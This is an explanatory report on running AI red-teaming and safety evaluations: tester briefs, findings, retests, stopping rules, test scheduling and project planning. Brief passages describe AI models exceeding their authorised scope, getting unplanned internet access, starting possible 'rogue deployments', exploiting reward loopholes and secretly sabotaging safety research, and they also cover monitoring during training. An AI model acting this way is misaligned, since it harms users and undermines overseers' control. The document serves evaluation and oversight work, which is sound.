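The wording of red teamers' instructions can change what they find. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 manual and 190 automated. The instructions varied along 13 dimensions, including the range of harms, the use of examples, the time allowed and length, which ranged from a single sentence to more than 500 words.

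To measure the effect, the researchers took five sets of instructions that Anthropic, Meta, AISI, the security firm Gray Swan and the Korean university KAIST had given to human testers. They had a language model rewrite each set for three kinds of harm (physical harm, psychological harm and harm to people's autonomy) at three levels of detail. For physical harm, the broadest version named only "physical harm", the intermediate one loss of life, and the most specific one a particular poison.

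This produced 45 sets of instructions. An AI attacker wrote 100 attacks from each, and the researchers ran them all against five models. Of the 22,500 attempts, 20,812 gave usable results. Another model scored each response out of ten, and a score of six or more counted as a success.

| Feature of the instructions | Share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Detail about the harm | Broad 18.3%; intermediate 16.1%; specific 17.3% |
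| Length | Short 18.0%; medium 14.9%; long 19.2% |
| Examples | With 21.7%; without 14.4% |
| Definitions of harm | With 15.1%; without 18.7% |

The averages across harm types obscure opposite effects of making instructions more specific. For psychological harm, the most specific instructions had the highest success rate, at 22.7%, compared with 20.7% for the broadest. For physical harm, the success rate fell from 14.6% to 12.5% as the instructions became more specific. It fell much more on GLM-5.2, the largest model in the study, from 13.9% to 5.3%. The researchers think that naming a severe physical harm triggered the model's refusals. Testing GLM-5.2 for physical harm with only the most specific instructions would have made it look much safer than testing it with only the broadest.

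The kind of harm affected the odds of success nearly as much as the choice of model. On average, changing the kind of harm shifted the odds by a factor of about 1.24, and changing the model by about 1.31. The four features in the table together explained about 6% of the variation in results. Also accounting for the model, the kind of harm and the original text raised this to about 10%.

The findings about length, examples and definitions are the least certain. Feffer and colleagues did not vary these features independently. Examples and definitions came with the five original texts, so any other difference between those texts could explain the results. No people took part as testers. A definition of harm may make an AI attacker or its target more likely to refuse, but it would hardly make a human tester refuse. The researchers also relied on one model for scoring and counted mild and severe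 harms alike. Their main results did hold when they used an unnamed leading commercial model as the attacker or the target.

A high success rate also doesn't necessarily mean many discoveries, because twenty successful attacks might all exploit one weakness. The study is a good reason to try several versions of a brief, but it is too weak to support a rule such as "always include examples".

### What to put in the brief

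For the invoice assistant, the developer could give half the testers a broad brief ("find ways in which this product could harm the company that uses it") and the other half a narrow one about unauthorised payments. If the two groups find different problems, the developer learns that neither brief was enough by itself. Every tester should receive:

- the purpose of the round, the exact version of the product and how to reach it;
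- the threat model, including what the imagined attacker knows and can access;
- the kinds of harm that count, with definitions and some borderline cases;
- the existing safeguards, unless the test depends on discovering them;
- the limits on what testers may do, such as a ban on using real bank accounts;
- the number of hours to spend, and the end date;
- the format for recording a finding and rating its severity;
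- the name of someone who answers questions, and of someone to call at once about a dangerous discovery or a distressing one.

Lawyers should review the limits on what the red team may test. In the UK, for example, making sexual images of children is a crime, and Ofcom warns that a red team could face prosecution if it tests directly whether a model will produce them.

Definitions are worth including despite the lower success rate, because without them one tester may report a late payment as a harm while another ignores it. If the developer worries that definitions will narrow the search, it can hold them back for one round. Microsoft recommends starting with open-ended testing, making a list of harms from the results, and giving that list to testers in later rounds. Testers should still report anything not on the list. Microsoft also suggests considering whether to assign testers different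 harms each round to keep their ideas fresh, and giving them time to learn the new subject.

Feffer and colleagues want developers to publish the instructions along with the results. If the full text would help attackers, developers can instead describe its length, scope and use of examples.

### Recording and sorting the findings

The testers' interface affects what they notice. OpenAI has given red teamers API access, which suits large numbers of attacks, and the ordinary product, which shows what a customer would experience. It has also used a platform that displays several responses to the same prompt side by side. At least some testing of the invoice assistant has to go through the real product, because a payment screen might stop an attack that works on the model alone.

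The system should automatically log the date, the model version, the full conversation and every action the assistant took. Testers can then concentrate on recording what a log cannot contain, such as why they think a result is harmful. OpenAI asks its testers for the type of problem, a risk rating and often the reasoning behind the rating. Somebody also has to be on call throughout, because a tester who cannot log in on the first morning may lose much of the available time.

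After a tester suggests a rating, a second person who did not build the product should confirm it. The developer of the invoice assistant might use four levels.

| Severity | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | An outsider can get the assistant to send them money | Tell the release lead the same day; no release until a retest succeeds |
| High | An employee can obtain colleagues' salaries | Repair and retest before release |
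| Medium | The assistant pays an invoice twice after an unclear request, and the company can recover the money | Name an owner and a date for the repair |
| Low | The assistant sends a supplier a rude reply | Add to the ordinary list of faults |

The rating should take into account how bad the harm is, how easily someone could cause it and whether anyone could undo it. Ease can be misleading when someone intends the harm. An expert told Ofcom that firms are less likely to act on a flaw that takes a long conversation to expose, such as one of more than 20 exchanges, because ordinary users do not behave like that. This makes sense for harms that users come across by accident, but it would be a bad reason to downgrade the payment flaw, because a thief would be willing to put in hours to exploit it.

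Some findings don't fit any existing rule. Red teamers discovered that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that can speak, sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked. Before engineers could fix this, OpenAI had to decide what the model should do. It chose to limit the assistant to its preset voices, then built protections and a test that detects any departure from them. A developer should expect a few such cases and name the person who will decide them.

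The number of reports is a poor measure of how common a problem is. Testers may file thirty reports of leaked salaries and one of a stolen payment only because most of them were looking at salaries. Microsoft therefore tells teams to make clear in their reports that examples do not measure how widespread a harm is. The developer needs a separate evaluation on a representative sample of requests to measure that.

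### Repairs and retests

At Microsoft, the red team finds the problems and the product teams fix them. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend repeated cycles of attack and repair, because a single round may leave the repairs untested. Experts told Ofcom that firms find it difficult to add safeguards after a red-team exercise and sometimes skip this step because they are eager to release a product. The campaign's budget should therefore include engineers' time for repairs and testers' time for at least one more round.

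The team has to start the retest by running the original attack repeatedly, because models do not always respond in the same way. If an attack used to work in three tries out of ten, it would fail ten times in a row about 3% of the time even if the engineers had changed nothing. The team should then try variations, since a filter may block only the exact wording of the original attack. The team also has to check that the assistant still pays legitimate invoices.

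A company's announcement that it has fixed a problem is weak evidence that the fix worked. Ofcom cites research by NewsGuard, a company that monitors misinformation, which found that chatbots from OpenAI and Google were producing as many false stories in 2023 as they had five months earlier. Both companies had reportedly strengthened their safeguards in the meantime.

Once the team has confirmed that a fix works, it can turn the finding into a repeatable test, as OpenAI did with its red teamers' prompts for DALL-E 3. For the salary leak, the test might contain the original request, 50 variations and 50 legitimate questions about pay. The developer can run it on every later version. Ahmad and colleagues consider repeatable tests especially important because outside red teaming takes so much time and money.

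### When to stop

If testers find nothing for a week, the system may be secure or the testers may have run out of ideas. Simple calculations can help the team decide whether to continue, but their assumptions rarely hold completely.

Suppose testers make 300 attempts to obtain a payment and every attempt fails. If the attempts are independent and each has the same chance *p* of success, the chance of 300 failures is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. This drops to 5% when *p* is about 1%, so the team has a 95% upper bound of about 1% on the success rate. Dividing three by the number of attempts gives approximately the same bound. Even a 1% rate may be too high, because someone who made 100 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

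A real attacker learns from failure, so the attempts are not independent and the chance of success changes. An attacker whose chance starts at 0.01% per attempt and doubles after every 50 attempts would fail 300 times in a row about 73% of the time. After those failures, they would have a 99% chance of succeeding within the next 200 attempts. A team that stopped at 300 and reported an upper bound of 1% would be badly wrong about this attacker.

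Counting testers is safer than counting attempts. If the 300 attempts came from ten people who each refined their approach over 30 tries, the team has at most ten independent trials. If all ten people failed, the upper bound on the chance that a similar person would succeed in 30 tries is 26%. This bound does not apply to someone who is more skilled or keeps trying for longer.

A different calculation helps to set the number of testers. If each has a 10% chance of finding a particular flaw, the chance that 20 testers all miss it is 0.9²⁰, or 12%. Reducing this to below 5% would take 29 testers. If each has only a 2% chance of finding a more obscure flaw, all 20 will miss it about two times in three. These figures assume that one tester's failure does not make another's more likely. But the 10% may mean that only one person in ten knows enough about foreign invoices to find the flaw. If all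 20 testers come from an office where nobody has that knowledge, they will all miss it.

The overlap between two groups' findings also gives an estimate of how many flaws remain. If one group finds 20 flaws, the other finds 15 and six are the same, the second group has found 30% of the first group's flaws. Assuming it has found the same share of all flaws, the estimated total is 15 ÷ 0.3, or 50. The groups have found 29 different flaws between them, so about 21 are still unknown. With such small numbers the estimate is very rough. An overlap of four would have given a total of 75, and an overlap of eight about 38.

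The estimated total will be too low if some flaws are much easier to find than others, because both groups tend to find the easy ones. For example, there might be ten easy flaws and 120 hard ones. If the first group finds eight easy and 12 hard flaws and the second finds seven easy and eight hard, their findings should overlap by about six flaws, nearly all of them easy. The estimate would then be about 50, when the true total is 130.

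Time limits probably make this bias worse. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) found that some testers with little time kept returning to subjects where harmful answers were easy to produce. The groups also have to work separately. Microsoft suggests a shared spreadsheet so testers can borrow ideas and avoid duplicating work, which is sensible for finding more flaws but makes the overlap between groups useless as an estimate. A team that wants both can keep the records separate in the first round and share them afterwards.

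None of these figures can show that a search is complete, so the team needs to write a stopping rule before the campaign. For the invoice assistant, the team might plan 400 hours of testing and add another 100 if the last 100 hours produce a new critical or high-severity flaw. It might pause early if a critical flaw forces engineers to redesign the payment system, since further attacks on the old design would be wasted.

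Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that securing an AI system is never finished, and that the practical aim is to make an attack cost more than it is worth. If a red team finds no successful attack, the final report should therefore describe how much effort went into trying. For example, if skilled attackers charge $100 an hour, 400 hours of failed attempts to steal a payment represent $40,000 of effort. That result is more reassuring for a small company with little in its account than for one that pays out millions every week.

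### The charge of "security theater"

Some critics doubt that such campaigns provide much assurance. In 2024, Feffer and colleagues examined six exercises, including those on GPT-4, Bing Chat and Anthropic's early Claude models. Every exercise uncovered problematic behaviour, but none led to a decision not to release the model. Only half produced public examples of the testers' findings, and it was often hard to tell whether the developer had dealt with the problems. The researchers warned that red teaming could become an "approval-stamping process", and that presenting it as an answer to every risk came close to "security theater".

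None of the six exercises stopped a release, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because a developer that finds a flaw, repairs it and checks the repair has good reason to go ahead. The lack of information about repairs is the more serious complaint. The critics relied on public documents, as they acknowledged, so they could not tell whether a company had fixed everything or nothing. They also found that, in every case, red teaming had revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed.

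OpenAI's red-teaming staff accept part of the criticism. Ahmad and colleagues write that red teaming is "not a panacea" and want to combine it with other evaluations, thresholds set by people outside the company, and accountability for the risks that testers discover. Ofcom likewise advises firms to set a safety threshold for each harm and to keep the option of cancelling a release. It gives the example of OpenAI, which limited access to Voice Engine, a tool that creates synthetic speech, after small-scale tests showed a high risk of misuse.

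Developers now publish more about what happened after the tests. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4o describes the voice problem and the tests that followed, and its card for GPT-6 Astra reports how often an outside firm's attacks succeeded. This answers some of the 2024 complaints, but OpenAI wrote both cards and chose much of what the testers examined. In 2026, Feffer and colleagues still found reports that mention red teaming without describing the instructions.

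The 2024 paper proposes that any public report should include at least the resources used in the campaign, whether the campaign met goals set in advance, what the developer did about the findings, and which other evaluations the developer ran. Most of this information would give little help to an attacker, so secrecy is a weak reason to omit it.

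## Scheduling tests around training and release

A developer may test a model because three months have passed, because training has used a set amount of compute, because a new checkpoint did well on a quick screening test, or because someone wants to release the model or give more employees access to it. The trigger determines how long a dangerous ability could exist before anyone looks for it. Once a test has started, the programme manager must work out whether it will finish before the decision it is meant to inform.

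### What starts a test

A fixed interval is easy to check, and it catches gradual changes such as better harnesses for a model already in use. But the deadline can arrive before the team is ready. Anthropic (2026) records in its safety policy's change log that in 2024 it finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. It said the delay had let its staff improve elicitation, and it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. Some of its evaluations had also lacked basic techniques such as best-of-N, in which the model makes several attempts and the evaluators keep the best one. The three-day delay hardly mattered, but the longer interval gave models twice as long to improve between tests.

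Triggering tests by training progress can catch a large run that falls between two scheduled tests. The first version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, aimed for a test at every sixfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. Later versions rely on early-warning tests, with an alert threshold low enough that a model should not reach the dangerous level before the next round. If a model would be dangerous at a score of 70%, and scores have risen by up to ten points between rounds, the threshold should be 60%. If the team tests half as often, the threshold should be 50%, and the team will have to investigate more false alarms.

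InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) describes an OpenAI proposal under which companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time a model was about to pass an agreed capability limit. OpenAI wants to base the limits on perplexity combined with other evaluations, which a developer could measure during training. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token, or piece of text, and lower is better. A model that on average gives the correct next token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of eight.

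Perplexity takes little compute to measure, but Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledges that the figures are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Two models could have the same perplexity and very different hacking abilities. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published figures, because they come from its internal code. Perplexity might be a useful signal to start testing early, but a developer should not postpone a test because perplexity has barely changed.

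### The rules at the main developers

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July combines a calendar with triggers for individual models. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of dangerous capability, and its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds reviews when a model moves from research to use by employees, and from there to release to customers.

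| Developer | Trigger | What has to follow |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Three to six months have passed since the last Risk Report | A new report on every publicly deployed model, and on internal models that significantly increase the risk from misalignment or automated research |
| Anthropic | It releases a model significantly more capable than any whose main risks it has publicly analysed | A published analysis of that model's risks |
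| Anthropic | It determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any it has publicly analysed | A published analysis within 30 days |
| OpenAI | A model reaches the High level | Safeguards before deployment |
| OpenAI | A model reaches the Critical level | Safeguards during development as well |
| OpenAI | A model is about to move to the next of the three stages | A safety review |

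Anthropic's dates set when it publishes an analysis, but its staff still have to decide which tests to run and when. The company says it cannot yet specify in advance which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. This is reasonable when tests become useless within months, but it leaves outsiders able to check whether a report was published on time more easily than whether the testing behind it was done on time.

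The reporting schedule also leaves a gap between when employees start using a model and when readers learn about it. Each Risk Report describes the situation on a date up to 30 days before publication. If employees start using a model the day after that date, and the next report appears six months after the first, readers may wait about seven months to learn about the model. The 30-day rule can shorten this wait, but the 30 days begin only when Anthropic determines that the model is significantly riskier. To avoid this gap, a programme should run the tests that need few resources before employees get access, and set a deadline for that determination.

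In its September 2025 framework, Google DeepMind extended its safety reviews beyond public launches to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly accelerate AI research.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 companies' policies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's, at 34%. They found the commitments so vague that it was often hard to tell whether a company had kept them. They scored earlier versions of the policies, but the trigger "significantly more capable" is vague in the same way. A developer could make it checkable by adding a number, such as a ten-point increase on a named test, while keeping the right to test sooner.

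### Timing rules in law

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that also covers internal use. According to Stelling and colleagues, a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. The fines give companies a reason to keep their promises but also to make them vague, since it is harder to show that a company broke a promise to test "regularly" than a promise to test every 90 days.

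Companies can sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Signatories agree to run light tests throughout a model's life, at trigger points based on factors such as time, training compute, stage of development and user access, and to complete a full risk assessment before putting the model on the market. They must give evaluation teams enough computing power for long runs and repeats, and adequate time, which the code suggests is at least 20 business days for most risks and methods. This figure is a guide rather than a fixed minimum, but programme managers can cite it when a product team offers less time.

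The law may eventually affect the pace of training too. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation covering risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI systems improve themselves, and the pace of frontier development. Amodei runs Anthropic, which would have to obey such a law. The company has delayed pretraining (the first and longest stage of training) of new frontier models by six weeks. InfoCom reports that Anthropic made this decision independently of any safety incidents.

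### How much time testers have had

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. For GPT-4, by contrast, OpenAI had started recruiting outside experts to test the model about seven months before its release. In The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, Johannes Heidecke of OpenAI replies that automated tests allow "a good balance" between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* also presents automated evaluations as a way to keep up with more frequent model updates, alongside slower investigations by experts.

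Heidecke's reply is convincing for repeatable tests, which computers can run overnight, but much less so for elicitation and transcript review, where people have to understand what went wrong. METR needs at least one to two weeks to test a model because people have to do the repairs and reviews.

In a survey, the Future of Life Institute asked AI companies for the longest continuous access that any outside evaluator had received before a release. OpenAI chose "more than two weeks" for o3, released in April 2025, and the Chinese company Zhipu AI chose "more than three weeks". xAI had commissioned no outside tests of dangerous abilities. OpenAI's answer is compatible with the Financial Times report, because one evaluator may have had that long while others had a few days.

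Evaluators' access depends on usage limits and model versions as well as the length of the testing window. OpenAI gave evaluators a higher usage cap for o3 than ordinary customers had, while Zhipu reported no limit. A test that needs 3,000 runs would take 15 days at 200 runs a day and three days at 1,000. OpenAI also gave outside evaluators early checkpoints of o3, which would have let them fix their harnesses before the final candidates arrived.

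Later testing windows vary widely. Apollo Research had only three days with GPT-6 Astra, while OpenAI had longer to determine whether the model had reached the Critical cyber level. OpenAI decided on 7 August 2026 that Astra might have reached it, and after further evaluations announced on 1 September that it had. The two dates are 17 working days apart, slightly less than the EU code's guide for a single evaluation.

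Evaluators can avoid release deadlines by assessing the company instead of the model. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March. It concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without people's knowledge or permission, but could not have made them very hard to shut down. No product launch depended on the findings, so nobody had a launch date to protect. METR intends to repeat the assessment periodically and tentatively planned the next for late 2026. A model that entered internal use on 17 March would therefore have waited months to be assessed, so periodic reviews need some trigger for models that arrive in between. Embedded assessments, such as Apollo's four months at OpenAI,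 also give evaluators more time than a release usually allows.

### Testing before and during training

Developers have started to test earlier because they have spent most of the money by the time a final checkpoint exists. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold while it trained and evaluated models at a smaller scale. It wanted to see how these models behaved, check that its safeguards worked and gather evidence of alignment before it committed to the full run. OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experiments several days after it restarted the full run, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI says upcoming Astra model requires stronger safety guardrails*.

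A smaller run can expose a reward that encourages cheating or a monitor that fails to record some of the model's actions, but it can't rule out abilities that appear only at larger scale. The developer therefore also needs tests during the large run, and a rule for what happens when one gives a bad result. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. The word "continuing" matters because a document written only before training doesn't cover what the model has learned since.

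Some checks now run continuously. OpenAI requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Detectors check the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to more thorough automated investigators. When an alert suggests a serious security violation, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. The company estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used by the monitored work, so $1 million of runs would need a budget of about $1.2 million. Researchers from Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will also analyse models during OpenAI's training runs, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

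An interim checkpoint may fail a task that the finished model will pass, so the team can't use a low score to clear the final version. A high score is more useful because it is a reason to tighten security and start the slower tests at once. Once the final version is ready, the team should repeat any test whose result could have changed.

Testing during training is also subject to interruptions that a test plan can't predict. After one of OpenAI's models got limited internet access on 20 September 2026, the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. If those days had fallen within an evaluation team's fixed 20-day window, the team would have lost more than half of its time. The plan should count only working days with access to the model, so that the deadline moves when access stops.

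### GPT-6.1 Astra: a release that tests stopped

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, in October 2026. On 28 September, Reuters cited a Wall Street Journal report that the company had shelved the release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. In November, OpenAI confirmed that it was holding the model back and gave this as an example of what it does when it needs more time to meet its safety standards.

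The case shows that red teaming and evaluation can stop a launch, despite complaints that they never do. It also shows why timing matters. The results arrived before customers had the model, and testers could observe the failure while the model was still inside the company. If OpenAI had tested only for dangerous knowledge, or had started testing in the week of the launch, it might have learned about the problem from its customers.

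The same result would not necessarily stop another company's release. OpenAI made the decision two months after the Hugging Face break-in, when another public failure would have been very damaging. It has not published a score that would let others judge how close the decision was. According to InfoCom, the company also says that pausing its training and evaluation put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it does not know whether other developers apply comparable standards. A developer under less scrutiny, with a rival about to launch, would find it harder to postpone a planned release.

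### Working out when a test will finish

Suppose a developer has allowed 20 working days between the arrival of the final checkpoint and the release decision. The team has five work packages left, of the kind used for the extortion test: checking the environment, eliciting the model's best performance, completing the runs, reviewing the transcripts and writing the report.

The **critical path** is the longest chain of jobs in which each can start only when the one before it is finished. Its length sets the earliest possible finishing date. Here each of the five jobs depends on the previous one, so all five are on the critical path and a day lost on any of them delays the report by a day. If someone can design the report's graphs while the model is running, that job is not on the path. It has slack, meaning it can be late by a certain amount without delaying the report.

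To allow for uncertainty, the team makes a **three-point estimate** of each job: how long it would take if everything went well, how long it will most likely take, and how long it would take if things went badly. The usual formulas are:

estimated mean = (best + 4 × likely + worst) ÷ 6

standard deviation = (worst − best) ÷ 6

The standard deviation measures how far the actual time is likely to fall from the mean. The team's estimates for this invented example are below, in working days.

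| Job | Best | Likely | Worst | Estimated mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment check | 1 | 2 | 6 | 2.5 | 0.8 |
| Elicitation | 3 | 5 | 14 | 6.2 | 1.8 |
| Runs | 2 | 3 | 7 | 3.5 | 0.8 |
| Transcript review | 3 | 5 | 15 | 6.3 | 2.0 |
| Report | 2 | 3 | 5 | 3.2 | 0.5 |
| Whole sequence | 11 | 18 | 47 | 21.7 | 3.0 |

The likely times add up to 18 days, two days less than the time available, but the estimated mean is 21.7 days because each job can overrun by much more than it can finish early. Elicitation, for example, might finish two days early or nine days late. A manager who adds up the likely times will therefore be late more often than not, even if every estimate is honest.

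If delays in one job are unrelated to delays in another, some will cancel out, so the standard deviation of the whole sequence is less than the sum of the five figures. To calculate it, the team squares the five standard deviations, adds the squares to get 9.0, and takes the square root, which is 3.0. If the total time follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), the team has about a 29% chance of finishing within 20 days and would need 25.5 days for a 90% chance.

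Delays in evaluation work often share a cause. If the new model formats its tool calls differently, for example, the environment check, the harness and the scoring program may all need repairs. In the extreme case where all delays move together, their standard deviations add up to 6.0 days, and the 90% date moves to 29.4 days. The chance of meeting the 20-day deadline rises to 39%, because when one step goes smoothly the others do too, but any overruns are likely to be much longer. The true figure probably lies between this case and the one where delays are independent.

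Suppose there is also a 30% chance that the review reveals a fault, such as a loophole that the model used to cheat, and the team has to repeat the runs and the review. Those two jobs take 9.8 days on average, so the risk adds about 2.9 days to the mean, which becomes 24.6. If the delays are otherwise independent, the 90% date moves much further, from 25.5 to about 33 days, and the chance of finishing within 20 days falls to about 20%. The mean moves less because it averages the seven in ten projects that lose no time to repeats with the three in ten that lose about ten days.

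Parallel work adds a further risk. Suppose a separate team is testing the model's safeguards, and the release lead needs both sets of results. If each team has an even chance of finishing by a given day, and their delays are unrelated, there is only a one-in-four chance that both will have finished by then. The manager therefore has to watch the second team's schedule too, even if that team is likely to finish slightly earlier.

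These calculations depend on accurate estimates, and people rarely imagine the worst case. An 11-day loss of access to the model, for example, would not appear in any of the five rows. The bell curve is also a rough approximation when a few long delays dominate. The team should record how long each job takes and compare this with its estimates. If transcript review has exceeded its "worst" time in two of the last eight evaluations, that figure is too low, even if the reviewers say they can meet it.

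### What can be done before the checkpoint arrives

The easiest way to shorten the schedule is to take tasks off the critical path. The team can check the environment with the previous model, or with an interim checkpoint of the new one if the developer will share it. The elicitation engineer can build and tune the harness on the same checkpoint, so that the final version needs only adjustments. If the environment check is finished beforehand and the remaining elicitation takes one, two or five days in the best, likely and worst cases, the estimated mean duration falls from 21.7 days to 15.3.

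Even with a 30% chance of having to repeat the runs and review, the team would then have about a 70% chance of finishing within 20 days, up from 20%. The time needed for a 90% chance of finishing would fall from about 33 days to between 26 and 27. The team would not have to work faster or test less, but the developer would have to provide a checkpoint several weeks before the final one. Outside evaluators should ask for this in their agreements.

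A full rehearsal on the interim checkpoint can also expose broken tasks and loopholes before they force a repeat. If the rehearsal reduced the chance of a repeat from 30% to 10%, the team would have about an 89% chance of meeting the deadline and a 90% chance of finishing within about 21 days.

Other preparation takes little time but can cause a long delay if someone forgets it:

- The release lead agrees with the team how to interpret the results, and which ones would delay the release.
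- The security team approves each tester's access.
- The programme manager books the reviewers and the subject experts for the expected dates, and for two further weeks in case of a repeat.
- The assessment lead writes the parts of the report that do not depend on the results.

Some work has to wait for the final checkpoint, which may perform badly with a harness tuned on an earlier one or be much stronger than expected. The engineer should therefore run a small set of practice tasks on the first day. If the scores differ greatly from those of the interim checkpoint, the team should return to its original estimate for elicitation and tell the release lead immediately, while the launch is still easy to reschedule.

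After this preparation, transcript review accounts for about three-quarters of the remaining uncertainty (a variance of 4.0 out of 5.4, excluding repeats), so more computing would help little. The team could instead start reading transcripts on the first day of the runs, so that the two jobs overlap and reviewers can find a faulty task before the model has attempted it hundreds of times. It could also train extra reviewers on the rehearsal transcripts.

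If the developer announces a launch for day 20, a team that is running late will face pressure to cut the review short, since the review is the longest job left near the end. The developer can wait for the results before announcing a launch date, or set the launch for the 90% date or later. If neither is possible, its leaders should agree in writing, before the checkpoint arrives, that an unfinished test delays the release.

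## Planning research whose tasks are uncertain

A manager can calculate when a release test will finish because the team knows which jobs remain. This does not work when a team is developing a new test or searching for unknown failures, because much of the work depends on what the team discovers.

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its model would secretly sabotage safety research that employees asked it to help with. No suitable test exists. The team building one expects to need realistic research tasks, an environment to run them in, and a way to tell sabotage from an honest mistake. It doesn't know how many designs it will have to try, or whether any will work. Leaders still have to decide how many people to assign, for how long, and when to give up.

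### The dispute over formal methods

Formal project management divides work into packages with owners, budgets and dates, and regularly compares progress with the plan. Other people can then see which tasks depend on which. If the engineer building the environment is two weeks late, the transcript reviewers find out before they have cleared their diaries. The owner has to explain the delay, and senior managers can move staff while there is still time.

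The US Exascale Computing Project, which developed software for supercomputers that perform a billion billion operations per second, is a good example of formal control over technically difficult work. *Scalable Delivery of Scalable Libraries and Tools* (2023), an account from inside the project, describes a tailored form of earned value, a method of comparing finished work with planned work. The method helped managers oversee 35 teams and detect staffing problems, technical difficulties and work they needed to redirect or end. The project met its formal performance targets. Nobody ran a similar project without earned value for comparison, so the account cannot show how much the method contributed, but it counts against the view that formal control never suits innovative software.

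The main argument against formal planning is that it relies on information the team may not have. Pich, Loch and De Meyer (2002) modelled projects mathematically and identified three strategies: following a plan made in advance ("instructionism"), changing the plan as the team learns, and trying several approaches and selecting the best. They found that classic project-management methods emphasise the first strategy and assume adequate information. A team can only add time to its plan for problems it can foresee, such as a late supplier.

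A detailed plan can also look more precise than the knowledge behind it. If a plan for the sabotage test lists 43 tasks ending on 14 May, leaders may trust it more than an estimate of "two to six months", even if the range better reflects what the team knows. Google's *ML project planning*, a guide to machine-learning projects, says that a team cannot estimate beforehand how many experiments it will need. In one competition it describes, 350 teams raised the best prediction quality from 35% to 65% in the first few weeks. The number of teams then grew to 1,400 within two weeks, but the best result only reached 68%. Extrapolating from the early progress or the number of teams would have greatly overestimated the later improvement.

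The third complaint is that a schedule encourages people to finish the planned task when another would be more useful. *Managing the Work*, a guide for small research teams, warns that if a manager always insists on the schedule, people will probably do extra work without admitting it. A transcript reviewer who notices a strange pattern of behaviour might investigate it in secret or ignore it to meet the week's quota. *Agile software development in an earned value world* (2016) describes a similar conflict in software. Earned-value methods tend to treat frequent replanning as a sign of trouble, while agile methods, which plan in short cycles, depend on it.

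Much of this dispute disappears once people specify what kind of work they mean. *PS2* (2012), a paper on managing the Pan-STARRS sky survey, recommends earned value but describes it as a popular tool for complex projects that are "technologically mature". PARCA's *Agile and EVM PM Desk Guide* (2016), from a US Defense Department office, considers agile methods and earned value complementary if managers tailor them to the programme. That is plausible, but the guide is for programmes with contractual reporting requirements, so it has little reason to address whether a team would be better off without earned value.

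### Earned value

To use earned value, a team budgets each piece of work before starting and "earns" that amount when it finishes the piece, whatever the actual cost. Suppose a team plans to review 1,000 transcripts in ten weeks at $100 each. After four weeks it has reviewed 300 and spent $45,000.

| Quantity | Meaning | After four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Planned value | Budget for the work that the team should have finished by now | $40,000 |
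| Earned value | Budget for the work that it has finished | $30,000 |
| Actual cost | Money spent so far | $45,000 |

Two subtractions give the standard measures:

schedule variance = earned value − planned value = −$10,000

cost variance = earned value − actual cost = −$15,000

Each transcript is costing $150 instead of $100. If nothing changes, the review will cost $150,000 and take more than 13 weeks. A manager who looked only at spending would see $45,000 against a planned $40,000 and might expect a 12% overrun instead of 50%. Supporters of earned value promise this kind of early warning, and here it comes with more than half of the planned time left.

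The forecast works because the transcripts are much alike. For the sabotage test, the team might budget $100,000 for four environments at $25,000 each. In week three it learns that the model recognises the first environment as a test in nearly every run, because of a feature that all four designs share. The team should stop and rethink the designs, but the abandoned ones would add no earned value. If it instead built all four on time and on budget, it would report zero cost and schedule variance for a worthless test.

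*Bridging the Gap Between Agility and Planning* (2026) argues for earned-value charts even in projects whose plans change often. Agile teams commonly use a burndown chart, which plots the work remaining. If a team finishes 20 tasks and adds 20 new ones, the line stays flat, as if the team had done nothing. An earned-value chart has separate lines for planned work, finished work and hours spent, so the 20 new tasks appear as a jump in planned work and the team's rate of progress stays visible. This is an improvement for teams whose task list keeps growing, but it doesn't show whether the tasks were worth doing.

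### Short cycles, rolling plans and limits on open work

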